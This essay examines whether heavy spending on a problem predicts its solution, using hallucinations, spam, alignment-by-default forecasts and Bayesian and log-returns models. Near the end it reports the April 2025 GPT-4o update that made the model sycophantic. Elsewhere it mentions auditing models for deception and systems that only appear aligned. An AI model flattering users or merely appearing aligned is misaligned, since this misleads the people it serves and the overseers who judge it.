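# Inferring that a problem will be solved from how much money is spent on it

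## The argument from spending and its five premises

The argument from spending is the inference that someone will solve a problem because companies are spending a lot of money on it, or because a fix would be profitable. People often apply it to technical faults in new products, such as hallucinations, the false statements that a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) presents as fact. *Tech experts are starting to doubt that ChatGPT and A.I. 'hallucinations' will...* (O'Brien, 2023) includes an example from August 2023 by Shane Orlick, the president of Jasper, a company that sells AI writing tools to marketing firms. Orlick did not expect an easy fix, but he was counting on companies like Google, which needs accurate content for its search engine, to put energy and resources into one. "I think they have to fix this problem," he said.

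Other people in the industry gave dates. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, said in June 2023 that hallucinations would be in "a much, much better place" in a year and a half or two years, and that people would no longer talk about them. *AI hallucinations will be solvable within a year, ex-Google AI researcher says* (Royle, 2024) reported an April 2024 forecast of "within a year" from Raza Habib, cofounder of the startup Humanloop. Habib gave the technical argument that before the last stages of training, a model's stated confidence matches fairly well how often it is right, so developers only have to preserve that match. Both periods had more or less ended by mid-2025. Language models were still making up court cases in legal briefs then, according to *Don't hallucinations show that modern AIs are weak?* (If Anyone Builds It, 2025), a page on the companion website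 to a book about the dangers of advanced AI.

The argument comes in three strengths. The boldest claim is that spending guarantees a solution, and a single well-funded problem that nobody ever solved would refute it. A more moderate claim is that spending makes a solution likely, so that someone who knows only that companies are spending billions on a problem should expect them to succeed. The most cautious claim is that spending is some evidence for a solution, because problems with money behind them have a better chance than problems without. If S stands for a solution by some date and M for heavy spending, the claims are:

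- guarantee: P(S | M) = 1
- likelihood: P(S | M) > 1/2
- evidence: P(S | M) > P(S | not M)

The cautious claim can be true even if success is unlikely. If problems that attract heavy spending have an 8 percent chance of being solved, and those that attract light spending have a 2 percent chance, then heavy spending is evidence of success, but failure is still much more likely. Orlick's position was milder than "they have to fix this" suggests. He did not know whether the models would ever be perfect, but thought they would probably keep getting better.

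### The five premises

Getting from the money to the solution takes five premises, each of which holds in some everyday cases and fails in others.

- The incentive premise: whoever pays for the work loses money while the fault remains. A baker whose oven burns the bread loses sales until she repairs it. If the oven is only noisy, the neighbours lose sleep and the baker loses nothing. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, an essay on markets and AI risk, uses a noisy bakery to explain why customers do not correct this. A business that ignores its noise can charge less, and one purchase hardly changes the noise, so people who would prefer a quieter street still buy the cheaper bread.
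- The allocation premise: the money goes to this problem and not merely to the industry around it. It holds for a family that pays a roofer to mend a leak. It fails for a family that spends ten times as much on a new kitchen and leaves the roof alone, although that family has spent more on its house.
- The tractability premise: more effort buys progress at a price someone will pay. Twice as many painters cover about twice as much wall in a day. No number of vets will keep a dog alive to the age of forty.
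- The detection premise: the company can tell a real fix from an apparent one. A plumber who mends a tap can see whether it still drips. A landlord who paints over a damp patch sees a dry wall, and so does the next tenant, until winter.
- The timing premise: the fix arrives before the harm it is meant to prevent. A driver who replaces worn tyres in October is in time for the ice. A town that finishes its flood wall a year after the flood has a good wall and ruined houses.

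Doubt about any one premise weakens the whole inference, and small doubts about each can combine into a large one. Suppose each premise has an 80 percent chance of holding, given that the ones before it hold. The chance that all five hold is then 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 percent. This is the chance that the spending leads to a solution in the way the argument describes. The overall chance of a solution may be higher, because a university laboratory may find a fix that no company paid for, or a fix may turn up as a by-product of other work.

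Disputes about a particular fault often come down to one premise. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told O'Brien that hallucination "isn't fixable", because a language model only ever produces likely strings of words and is right by chance. She was denying tractability, and her point doesn't depend on Google's motives. Orlick gave a reason to doubt the incentive premise in his own part of the market. His customers wanted fresh ideas for marketing pitches, and he said hallucinations were "an added bonus" for them. *AI values will be shaped by a variety of forces*, a forum post, describes a good incentive without assuming tractability. It predicts that customers will shape the values of AI systems, because companies that ignore their customers usually lose to companies that don't, but only if someone first solves the technical problems of alignment, which means getting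 an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend.

### What counts as solved

A problem counts as solved when the product meets a stated level of reliability over a stated range of conditions. It is partially solved when the product meets that level over only part of the range. For example, a driverless taxi service may be safe in some cities but not yet able to operate in others. If the level and range are not stated, two people can look at the same facts and disagree about whether a forecast came true.

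Junk e-mail is an example. In January 2004 Bill Gates, then chairman of Microsoft, said at the World Economic Forum in Davos, "Two years from now, spam will be solved." CBS News, in *Gates: Spam To Be Canned By 2006*, described three methods he had in mind. A sender might have to solve a puzzle that only a human can handle, or the sender's computer might have to do a calculation that is trivial for a few messages but takes too much computing power for millions. In the third method, which Gates thought would win in the long run, recipients would charge strangers a small sum for unwanted mail.

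Microsoft did put work into the problem itself. A year later, the InternetNews article *Gates Wants to Can Spam — Fast* listed filtering software for mail servers, a scheme called Sender ID, and more than 100,000 trap accounts that Microsoft monitored to catch spam. So the allocation premise held, and the incentive premise presumably did too, since Microsoft ran one of the large e-mail services.

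Whether Gates was right depends on whether one measures the spam sent or the spam people see in their inboxes. He was badly wrong about the amount sent. Spam made up about 60 percent of e-mail when he spoke, according to a filtering company cited in Datamation's *Gates Predicts Death of Spam*, and later reached 97 percent by Microsoft's own count, as Cluley noted in *Microsoft admits Bill Gates was wrong*. His forecast looks much better, though late, when judged by what reached inboxes. In *Bill Gates was right about spam*, Merill (2008) reported that his filter had caught 19,326 spam messages in 30 days, let none through and wrongly flagged nothing. One inbox is weak evidence about others, but it shows that near-perfect filtering was possible while the network was still full of spam. Merill was using Gmail's filter, while Microsoft's own mail program was marking his messages to himself as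 junk, so a forecast that somebody would solve the problem did better than a forecast that Microsoft would.

The deadline matters too. Security firms in CRN's *Bill Gates' Spam Prediction Misses Target* judged that the forecast had failed. Scott Chasin, technology chief of the e-mail security company MX Logic, said any internet user could see this just by logging in. Microsoft had by then loosened the target. Shortly after the Davos speech, a spokesman told Datamation that spam would be down to "a very manageable level", which is much easier to achieve than eliminating it. Duncan concluded in *Update on Microsoft's Spam Solution Promise* that whether the problem was solved depends on how one defines "solving".

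The forecasts about hallucinations also leave unclear what would count as solving the problem. Altman's "much better place" requires only improvement, while his remark that people would stop talking about the subject requires hallucinations to nearly disappear. Habib thought models could be useful even if the fault wasn't solved, because designers can build products that tolerate errors, for example by showing citations that a reader can check. A marketing firm may be content with a level of accuracy that would be dangerous in a medical adviser. Bender added that if models become right more often, the remaining errors are likely to be obscure and harder for readers to notice, so a lower error rate could leave a user less able to catch them.

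### Money in the industry and money on the problem

The sums that people quote in support of the argument are usually totals for a whole industry. *AI hallucinates because it's trained to fake answers it doesn't know*, a news item from Arizona State University's Fulton Schools of Engineering, mentioned hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in AI tools alongside the unsolved problem of hallucination. O'Brien cited a McKinsey Global Institute projection that generative AI would add between $2.6 trillion and $4.4 trillion to the world economy. The second figure is a forecast of benefits rather than spending, and neither figure is the amount that companies spend on making models more truthful.

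Total spending can be much larger than the part spent on the problem. If an industry invests $100 billion, mostly in chips and buildings, and a thousandth of it goes to a particular fault, the industry is spending $100 million on that fault. Whether this is a lot depends on the fault. The argument should use this smaller figure, which companies seldom report separately.

The chance to make a lot of money can even draw spending away from a problem. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) quotes industry insiders as saying that the race for AI supremacy may be impossible to reconcile with the push for safety. The article's headline gives the $7 trillion at stake as the reason safety may always come second. The same trillions therefore appear in arguments for opposite conclusions. They show that companies badly want to sell AI systems, but it takes a further argument to show that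 a given fault hinders sales.

### Arguments that resemble it

Three other arguments also start from how much money a problem attracts, and are easy to confuse with the argument from spending.

Charitable donors often ask how neglected a problem is, meaning how little money and work it already receives. If companies are paying for the research anyway, one more donation adds little, and the donor should give elsewhere. A commenter on *Want to win the AGI race?*, an essay about the commercial value of alignment research, argued that research that commercial interests directly reward is the least likely to be neglected, so extra attention should go to problems the market ignores. This is advice about where to give next, and it does not imply that the money already committed will solve the problem. If no sum could solve it, the new donation and the billions committed before it would all be wasted.

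The sunk-cost argument uses past spending to justify continuing a project. For example, managers may say that their company has already put $5 billion into a project and cannot stop now. Economists regard this as a mistake, since the company will not get the $5 billion back either way and should compare only future costs with future gains. The argument from spending is a prediction and need not involve this mistake. But managers who cannot bring themselves to stop will keep spending on hopeless projects, and an outsider who takes that spending as a sign of promise will be misled.

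The argument from market efficiency leads to nearly the opposite conclusion. If a profitable fix were available, somebody would already have made it, just as somebody would already have picked up a banknote lying on a busy pavement. A fault that remains after years of well-paid work therefore probably has no cheap fix. The argument from spending also starts from the profit in a fix, but there it is a reason to expect a solution later.

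A problem can thus have many funders and still be unsolved, and observers can draw opposite conclusions from this. If Anyone Builds It observed that a fix for hallucinations would be lucrative and that many people were working on one. Readers could conclude that someone would soon stumble on a clever insight, or that the problem was "particularly pernicious" because it had already lasted a few years. The page does not endorse either conclusion. Which one is right depends on how tractable the problem is, and that can't be determined from the size of the reward or the number of people working on it.

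### Alignment by default

The stakes of the argument from spending are highest in the debate over whether AI alignment will come about "by default", without special effort. One contributor to LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, split this idea into three theses and assigned them rough probabilities.

| Thesis | What is enough to produce aligned AI | Credence |
|---|---|---|
| Default techniques | Ordinary training methods, such as careful labelling of data | 15% |
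| Default market | Competition to build products that people want, if ordinary training is not enough | 30% |
| Default government | Familiar tools such as liability law, safety standards and audits, if the market is not enough | 20% |
| None of these | Something more unusual | 35% |

Only the market thesis is a version of the argument from spending. Someone with no view about incentives can still believe that current techniques already work. The blogger agarriga is fairly convinced that they do, based on how language models behave (*Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*). An earlier post, *Alignment By Default*, put the chance that deep learning on its current course produces aligned AI at about 10 percent.

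The contributor worded the table's market and government credences as conditional ("given training isn't", "given market isn't"), but the four numbers in the table add up to 100, as unconditional shares would. If the numbers are conditional, the market gets 30 percent of the remaining 85, which is 25.5 points, and government gets 20 percent of the 59.5 then left, which is 11.9. That leaves 47.6 percent for "something more unusual" instead of 35. If they are unconditional, the market's chance of succeeding where techniques alone fail is 30 out of 85, or about 35 percent. The contributor did call the numbers rough. A commenter objected that the researchers who apply ordinary techniques already have a strong motive to avoid building something that kills them, so it is unclear why customer preference should add twice as much again to the chance of success. Another reply said that markets do not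 reward harmless products at all and that regulation does.

The most prominent recent defender of the market view is Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta. On September 15, 2026, he rejected calls for an industry-wide slowdown, which Dario Amodei of Anthropic had proposed and Altman had supported. He wrote that people will not want agents that "don't do what they ask", and that this gives AI companies a strong natural incentive to improve alignment (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse for Months* (Business Times, 2026) also quotes him as saying, "Any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind." He added that companies face significant liability if their models cause harm. He cited Meta's decision to delay its own agent, Muse, for several months while engineers worked on safety and security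 as evidence that companies act on these incentives. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, similarly thinks companies should pause if their products are unsafe and otherwise "run as fast as they can".

The case is stronger with evidence and arguments that Zuckerberg did not give. Business customers do appear to pay for safety. Kahn, in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*, credited the company's emphasis on safety with helping it win over large firms. *Want to win the AGI race?* adds that the public, the press and governments may refuse to let anyone deploy a very powerful system without convincing evidence that it is safe. A lack of alignment would then limit sales, so achieving alignment would be worth a great deal of money. Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argues that competition has produced better tools for finding faults,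 which is one answer to the worry about detection. One such tool is Petri, an automated auditor that puts a model through realistic scenarios and tries to draw out deception or sabotage while a separate model scores the results. Scores for misaligned behaviour fell substantially during 2025, even as the models became more capable.

This case supports the incentive premise well for faults that customers notice, but it is weaker on timing and detection. Rinehart calls it an open question whether testing and correction can keep pace with more capable models. The commenter on *Want to win the AGI race?* objected that customers reward a system for appearing to do what they want, so one that only appears to do it will sell just as well until customers notice the difference.

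Zuckerberg's version also treats the problem as solved when an agent is aligned with its customer. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay published the month before, he called it "fundamentally flawed" to think that developers could align one superintelligence with everybody, since people's values conflict. He proposed relying on a balance of power between many users with their own agents. A market could fully meet his standard and still leave open what happens when an agent faithfully does something that its owner wants but other people do not. The customer has no complaint in that case, so the incentive has to come from liability or the law.

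## What a large sum spent says about the chance of success

If companies have spent a lot of money on a problem without solving it, an observer can take the spending as a reason for hope or for doubt, as *If Anyone Builds It* noted about hallucinations. Which reason is stronger depends on how likely success was in the first place.

Suppose that a fault is either easy or hard to fix, and that the two are equally likely before anyone starts work. Companies then spend $10 billion on it. An easy fault has only a 10 percent chance of surviving that much work, and a hard one has a 95 percent chance. If the fault does survive, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives:

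P(easy | unsolved) = (0.5 × 0.10) / (0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.095

The chance that the fault is easy has fallen from 50 percent to about 10 percent, so further spending is less likely to succeed. If a second $10 billion had the same 90 percent chance of fixing an easy fault and 5 percent chance of fixing a hard one, its chance of success would be about 13 percent, down from 47.5 percent for the first.

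A neglected fault has better odds of being fixed. Suppose companies have done so little work on it that it would have a 90 percent chance of remaining if it were easy to fix and a 99.5 percent chance if it were hard. The chance that it is easy is still 47 percent, and $10 billion of new spending has about a 45 percent chance of fixing it. So a record of expensive failure lowers the chance that a given amount of new spending will succeed, unless the earlier work left behind tools or partial results that improve the next attempt. The chance of an eventual solution can still be good, because companies that have spent heavily on a problem often keep spending.

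Failure so far is strong evidence of difficulty in this example because an easy fault would probably have been fixed by now, but it is much weaker evidence if nobody expected success so soon. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Davidson estimated the chance that researchers would build artificial general intelligence (AGI, software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person) by 2036. He used only the amount of effort since 1956 and its lack of success by the end of 2020. Laplace's rule of succession, an old formula for estimating the chance of an event from its record alone, treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. After n failures, it puts the chance of success in the next year at 1/(n + 2). This gave 20 percent by 2036, but it also implies a 50 percent chance of success in the first year, which Davidson thought far too high.

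Davidson preferred a first-year chance of about 1 in 300. Under his version of the rule, the chance after n failed years is 1/(300 + n), so 65 years of failure only reduce it to 1 in 365. The yearly chances from then until 2036 add up to about 4 percent. The estimate rose to 8 percent when he counted growth in researchers' total effort instead of years, and to 15 percent when he counted growth in computing power, because he expected both to grow quickly. He deliberately left out direct evidence of how close researchers were to succeeding. AI has advanced so much since then that this evidence now matters far more than the number of failed years.

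### A model of unknown difficulty

Most problems have more than two possible levels of difficulty. In *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (Global Priorities Project, 2014), the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed a model for one-off problems, such as building an economical fusion reactor, whose difficulty nobody can estimate even to the nearest power of ten. In the model, a problem stays completely unsolved until total spending reaches a threshold, D, and is then completely solved. A problem's difficulty is roughly this uncertain if no tenfold range, from X to 10X, has more than a 30 percent chance of containing D.

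The model then spreads the probability evenly over a logarithmic scale, from the lowest plausible difficulty, x, to the highest, y. On such a scale the step from $1 billion to $10 billion is as long as the step from $10 billion to $100 billion, so each is equally likely to contain D. The chance that a total of z is enough equals the share of the scale that z covers:

P(solved by z) = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

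Doubling the total from z to 2z adds ln 2 to the top of this fraction, whatever z is. Every doubling therefore adds the same amount to the chance of success, ln 2 / ln(y/x), which is what "logarithmic returns" means. A single extra dollar adds 1/(z ln(y/x)), an amount that halves each time the total doubles.

If people have already spent z in vain, D must be larger than z. The part of the scale below z drops out, and the rest has to be scaled up so that it sums to 1 again. The chance that a larger total, Z, will be enough is then:

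P(solved by Z | unsolved at z) = ln(Z/z) / ln(y/z)

Suppose solving a problem will take somewhere between $1 billion and $10 trillion, with the probability spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. Each of the four tenfold steps in that range has a 25 percent chance of containing the required amount, so the range passes the test of ignorance. Companies have spent $100 billion without success, which rules out the two lowest steps. Raising the total to $200 billion would then have about a 15 percent chance of solving the problem, and raising it to $1 trillion would have a 50 percent chance.

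It may also be that no sum in this range is enough to solve the problem. Suppose the chance of that was 20 percent at the start, leaving 20 percent for each of the four steps. If the first $100 billion is spent without success, two steps and the impossible case remain, all equally likely. The chance that no sum in the range is enough has then risen from 20 to 33 percent. Each remaining step also has a 33 percent chance of success, a third lower than the 50 percent it would have if some sum in the range were certain to be enough.

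| Further spending, after $100 billion in vain | Chance of success if some sum in the range must suffice | Chance of success with a 20% prior that none does |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 2% | 1% |
| $100 billion | 15% | 10% |
| $900 billion | 50% | 33% |
| $9.9 trillion | 100% | 67% |

The first row shows that the chance that a given sum will solve a problem depends on how much people have already spent. If the total so far were $1 billion instead of $100 billion, a further $10 billion would have a 26 percent chance of success instead of 2 percent (leaving aside the impossible case). Someone who argues that a problem will soon be solved because companies are putting $10 billion into it therefore needs to know how much was spent before.

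### Where the even spread comes from

Cotton-Barratt started from a slightly different curve. If people know nothing about the scale of a problem, their beliefs should be the same whether they count in dollars or millions of dollars. This leads to a power law, which after some unsuccessful spending becomes a Pareto distribution, a curve with a long tail of very large values. Benja Fallenstein and Alex Mennen had used the same distribution to forecast when researchers would know how far they were from AGI, according to *New Paper*, an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

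With a Pareto distribution, if z dollars have been spent without success, an extra dollar has a chance of α/z of solving the problem, where α sets how quickly the tail thins out. If α is 0.3, every tenfold increase in the total has about a 50 percent chance of success, no matter how many have already failed. With the even spread, the chance for the next tenfold step rises with every failure, from 25 percent to 33, 50 and finally 100, because a solution must turn up before the money reaches y. This rise is an artefact of the upper limit, and a good reason to keep some probability for the possibility that the problem can't be solved. Under both distributions, the value of an extra dollar is roughly proportional to 1/z.

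Cotton-Barratt mostly worked with the even spread because people find it easier to guess an upper limit than a value for α. He presented it as an approximation to a smooth, single-peaked curve, and thought it would rarely be wrong by much more than a factor of 2 in the middle of the range. He noted that the Pareto distribution implies a real chance of success at any minute, even when researchers can see they are far from a solution.

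One reader of the post objected by asking how long Cotton-Barratt expected to practise Wingardium Leviosa, the levitation spell from Harry Potter, before it worked. Cotton-Barratt conceded that the model assumes a solution is possible, and suggested multiplying the result by the probability that it is. He saw little practical need to track how this probability changes over time, since a funder deciding today can use today's best estimate. But someone judging the argument from spending usually has a long record of failure to learn from, and in the example above that record raised the chance that the problem is impossible to solve from 20 to 33 percent.

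Another reader asked whether the difficulties of any set of solved problems had ever followed a Pareto distribution. Cotton-Barratt answered that he wasn't really defending that distribution and referred to Fallenstein and Mennen's reasons for it. The same reader doubted that technical progress is all or nothing, and Cotton-Barratt agreed that it often isn't. For example, spam and hallucinations can be reduced without being eliminated. The model still applies if D is the cost of reaching one stated level of reliability, but each higher level then has its own D, and reaching the next level may cost far more than reaching the last.

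### Returns across a whole field

The even spread describes ignorance about a single problem, which may be solved tomorrow or never. For a field with many problems, logarithmic returns can also describe what happens as money is spent. Cotton-Barratt assumed that the difficulties of a field's problems are spread over several powers of ten and that harder problems are no more valuable than easy ones. There are then about as many problems that cost between $1 million and $10 million as between $10 million and $100 million. Solving the more expensive group does as much good but costs ten times as much. The result changes little if researchers work on every problem at once instead of picking the best ones first.

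The philosopher Nicholas Rescher had reached the same law from the history of science in 1978, which Cotton-Barratt learned after making his own prediction. Rescher observed that first-rate discoveries came at a steady rate while the resources used to make them grew exponentially. Economists call this pattern declining research productivity. The law is less reliable early and late in a field's development. Roland Wagner-Döbler found logarithmic returns in mature fields but square-root returns in young ones, where four times the resources would give twice the output. But he counted first-rate contributors, and it is unclear how well their number measures progress.

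*Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, a forum post, uses a different assumption and derives returns that diminish more slowly when there are a great many slightly useful ways to spend money. With the parameter value that the funder Open Philanthropy used for grants by the charity evaluator GiveWell, ten times the money does about four times as much good. In a comment, Cotton-Barratt said he was still drawn to the even spread for important research breakthroughs. He thought the post's curve might suit research funding in general, because a funder who advertises that it will pay for research will find plenty of mediocre work to fund.

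### Do problems differ much in tractability?

If returns are logarithmic, most problems may be about equally responsive to money. Thomas Kwa argued this in a 2022 forum post, *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*. He measured tractability as the expected share of a problem that a doubling of resources would solve, and took 10 percent as a baseline. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, for the same 10 percent. Kwa thought humanity would do better than this on most solvable problems. One doubling would solve a problem ten times more tractable than the baseline, and such opportunities are rare. That leaves most problems in the hundredfold range between the two.

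In an earlier post, Cotton-Barratt had explained why tractability varies so little. His formula for it is:

tractability = θ × p / ln(y/z)

Here p is the chance of success by the time the total reaches y, and θ corrects for cases where the even spread is a bad description. The logarithm shrinks large differences. If y is ten times what people have spent so far, ln(y/z) is 2.3, and if y is a million times as much, ln(y/z) is 13.8. Making the upper limit y 100,000 times higher therefore lowers tractability only by a factor of six.

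However, p and θ can be close to zero, and then tractability is too. For a perpetual motion machine, p is tiny. Travel to other stars may be possible, but nobody could do it soon on any plausible budget, so θ is tiny. Kwa made similar exceptions for problems that have no solution in theory and those for which nobody has a plan of attack. He quoted the mathematician Richard Hamming, who said that his colleagues at Bell Labs never worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity because they had no way to begin. The hundredfold range therefore applies only to problems already known to be soluble and within reach. Emily Bender's view that hallucination "isn't fixable" amounts to saying that p is near zero, and Kwa's argument is not evidence against that.

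Some problems have a known minimum cost. A commenter on Kwa's post pointed out that raising spending on a COVID vaccine from $1 million to $2 million would not have given an appreciable chance of developing and distributing one, because $2 million could not even pay for deliveries to billions of people. Going from $100 billion to $200 billion would have. The commenter called logarithmic returns an "ignorance prior", which people should drop once they understand a problem's structure. The argument from spending is strongest when a slow but certain method has a known price, because enough money will then solve the problem even if nobody finds a quicker method.

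Commenters also disagreed about how much past failure should lower the estimated chance of success. They considered a high school student who has spent 100 hours on a maths problem without solving it. One commenter would put the chance of solving it in the next 100 hours above 1 percent, even if the problem looked very hard, because the student might find some trick. Another thought a figure below 1 percent was reasonable if the student had tried every tool they knew and couldn't learn new ones. Companies can hire people with new skills, which supports the higher estimate, but more money does not help much if nobody has the missing idea.

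### Bad approaches and hard problems

So far we have assumed that money buys generic effort. In practice, researchers also choose between approaches, and when one fails they can't tell whether the approach was bad or the problem is hard. Wu (2026), in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, works out the best way to search under this uncertainty.

Wu's solver has one unit of effort at each moment and starts with no ideas. Thinking of a new approach costs a fixed amount. Each approach has a certain chance of being valid, independently of the others, and work on a flawed one never succeeds. Work on a valid approach succeeds at a random time, which comes sooner on average if the problem is easy. The solver sees only whether it has succeeded yet.

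If the solver knows how hard the problem is, the best plan is to work on each approach for the same length of time and then drop it for good. If they don't know, they return to abandoned approaches and work longer on the ones they already have before trying anything new.

In one of Wu's examples, each approach has a 75 percent chance of being valid, and the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. A valid approach takes an average of one unit of time to solve the hard version and half a unit to solve the easy one. The solver works on the first approach until time 1.06 and on the second until 2.12. They then split their effort between the two until 2.25, when they start a third.

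Bayes' rule explains why the solver returns to the first approach. By the time the solver drops it, the chance that it is valid has fallen from 75 to 41 percent, and the chance that the problem is hard has risen from 50 to 60 percent. After the second approach also fails, the chance that the problem is hard rises to 69 percent. The chance that the first approach is valid then rises slightly, to 43 percent, because its failure is now more likely to be due to the difficulty of the problem. So a company that revives an old idea may have learned only that its problem is harder than it had hoped.

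A solver can also persist while becoming more pessimistic. Wu proves that if the hard version is slow to solve but not impossible, the solver never stops looking for new approaches, even if they would not have started had they known the problem was hard. After long enough without success, they conclude that all the approaches so far were probably flawed. Work on a flawed approach reveals nothing about difficulty, so their estimate of the difficulty gradually returns to its initial value, and a new approach seems worthwhile again. If the hard version is impossible, they eventually stop looking for new approaches. Continued work is thus weak evidence that a solution is near. The model is less informative about larger budgets, because the solver's effort is fixed and the only cost is that of new ideas.

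Wu then adds an investor, who cannot see which approaches an entrepreneur is working on and offers the entrepreneur a share of the value of success. The entrepreneur pays the whole cost of new ideas but gets only part of the reward, and so spends longer on each approach and tries fewer of them than would be best for the two together. A given amount of effort is then less likely to succeed than it could be.

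The best contract between an investor and an entrepreneur changes over time. If both know how hard the problem is, the investor offers the entrepreneur a smaller share for later success, to encourage them to try many approaches early. If both are still learning how hard it is, the investor may raise the share as they become more pessimistic, because otherwise the entrepreneur would stop exploring. An outsider who saw only the larger offer might mistake it for growing confidence.

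### Investment as testimony

People who can't judge a technical problem themselves often rely on the investors' judgement. The companies employ experts, and surely they would not stake $10 billion unless they expected to succeed. But whether a bet is worth making depends on the size of the prize as well as the chance of winning it. If success is worth $200 billion, a $10 billion stake breaks even when:

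p × $200 billion = $10 billion, so p = 5 percent

If success would return 20 times the investment, a company should invest whether it sees a 6 percent or a 90 percent chance of success. The investment therefore shows only that the company's estimate is probably above 5 percent. A cautious company that wants to triple its money on average would need a 15 percent chance, and it would still consider failure much more likely than success.

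A large investment is some evidence of success, but often not much. Suppose an outsider thinks a company's private estimate is equally likely to be 1, 4, 10 or 25 percent, an average of 10 percent. When the company invests, the outsider can rule out the two lowest figures, and the average rises to 17.5 percent. This supports the opening section's cautious claim that spending is some evidence for a solution, but not the claim that spending makes a solution likely.

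Cotton-Barratt showed how the ideal amount for a single funder to spend depends on the benefit of a solution and the tractability of the problem. An extra dollar of research this year has a chance k/z of bringing the solution a year earlier, where k is tractability and z is total spending so far. Solving the problem a year earlier is worth a year's benefit, B. The funder should spend until the expected benefit of another dollar, kB/z, equals the interest rate i it would earn in the bank, which happens when z = kB/i.

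With interest at 3 percent, $100 billion is the ideal total to spend on a problem with k = 1/15 and a benefit of $45 billion a year, but also on one that is a tenth as tractable and worth $450 billion a year. Someone who knows only the total can't tell which of the two problems it was spent on. Similarly, Cotton-Barratt's rough figures for nuclear fusion suggest that research could be worth funding at very different chances of success. He assumed a 50 percent chance of success by the time the world had spent a hundred times as much as it had so far, and calculated that each dollar of research would bring society $22. At 2.5 percent, each dollar would still bring about $1.10.

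Several companies competing for the same prize are better evidence than one. If five companies each spend $10 billion and only one can win the $200 billion, they spend $50 billion in total and break even on average only if the chance that one of them succeeds is at least 25 percent. Inferring those odds from their spending assumes that each company allows for its competitors. If each believes it is the likely winner, all five may invest even when the chance that any of them succeeds is much lower.

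Venture capitalists, who fund young companies in return for a share of them, are the best-documented case of investors who expect most of their bets to fail. *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2014) describes the chances of success as low, extremely skewed and unknowable before someone invests. About 55 percent of the start-ups that received venture capital between 1985 and 2009 ended at a loss, according to Thought Economics' summary of the paper. About 6 percent returned more than five times the money invested, and these companies produced over half of the gross returns.

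Data from the investment firm Correlation Ventures look much the same. Levine (2014), in *Venture Outcomes are Even More Skewed Than You Think*, reported that 65 percent of more than 21,000 financings failed to return the capital. After a long boom, Levine (2019), in *The Markets Are Great . . . but Venture Outcomes Haven't Changed Much*, found that almost two thirds of financings over the past decade had lost money and fewer than 4 percent had returned at least ten times the investment.

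Investors can make a profit on these odds because a few large returns cover the losses. CFA Institute (2026) lists returns of 20, 50 and 100 times the investment as the extreme outliers that matter to a venture portfolio. A fund that puts $1 million into each of 100 companies ends with $111 million if 65 return nothing, 31 return the original $1 million and four return 20 times that. All 100 investments were sensible, even though one picked at random had a 4 percent chance of being a big success.

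The same data give a little support to the argument from spending. According to Wccftech's *VCs Lose a Lot of Money Hunting for the 10x Return*, Correlation Ventures found that almost two thirds of the financings lost money, compared with about 51 percent of the capital. Larger investments therefore lost money less often than small ones. Investors may have been right to put more into the better prospects, or the large sums may have gone to older companies that had already proved themselves. A start-up can also solve its technical problem and still lose its investors' money, so these figures are only a rough guide to how often well-funded technical work succeeds.

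Investors can accept an even lower chance of success if they are able to stop early. Suppose the $10 billion project begins with a $1 billion trial that reveals whether the rest will work, and the company spends the other $9 billion only if it will. The expected cost is then $1 billion plus p times $9 billion, and the project breaks even at a chance of about 0.5 percent instead of 5 percent. A company's decision to begin such a project is therefore very weak evidence that it will succeed. Its decision to continue after the trial is much better evidence, provided that the company would have stopped if the trial had gone badly.

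## Whether companies profit from the fix, and whether the money goes to it

A company gains from fixing a fault only if the fix costs less than the part of the harm that reaches the company, through refunds, fines, lawsuits or customers who leave. If a fault does H dollars of harm a year and a share s of that reaches the company, a fix that costs C a year pays for itself when:

C < s × H

A fix is worthwhile for society whenever it costs less than the harm it prevents. Suppose a fault does $100 million of harm a year and a fix would cost $20 million. A company that bears half the harm saves a net $30 million by fixing it. A company that bears a tenth would spend $20 million to save $10 million, so it leaves the fault alone, however rich it is.

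The share can be small because the harm falls on people who aren't customers, or because customers like the fault. Even a fix that customers would pay for can be unprofitable if their money comes too late.

### Harm that falls on other people

Like the noisy bakery, a coal-fired power station can harm other people without losing customers. The sulphur dioxide from its chimneys may fall as acid rain hundreds of miles away. In *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation*, Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell (2005) used patents to trace American work on equipment that removes the gas from chimney smoke. Inventors patented little of this equipment until the federal government began to regulate emissions around 1970, and much more afterwards. Power companies could have paid for research on it earlier, but they had little reason to buy the equipment.

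The same goes for an AI system that writes convincing fraudulent e-mails, since the people who lose their savings were never its customers.

Companies also miss out on most of the benefit of solving a problem, because competitors copy the solution and customers pay less than it is worth to them. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators kept about 2 percent of the total value of their innovations. Two percent of a very large benefit can still be a good return, so companies keep innovating. But a solution's value to the world is a poor guide to whether companies will work on it.

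### Faults that customers like

Sycophancy is a chatbot's habit of flattering users and agreeing with them when it shouldn't. It can harm customers, but they may enjoy it. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, so if people give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, training makes the chatbot agree more often.

This happened to OpenAI in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then one of the main models behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Engineers had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and had made other changes that each looked beneficial. The company believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

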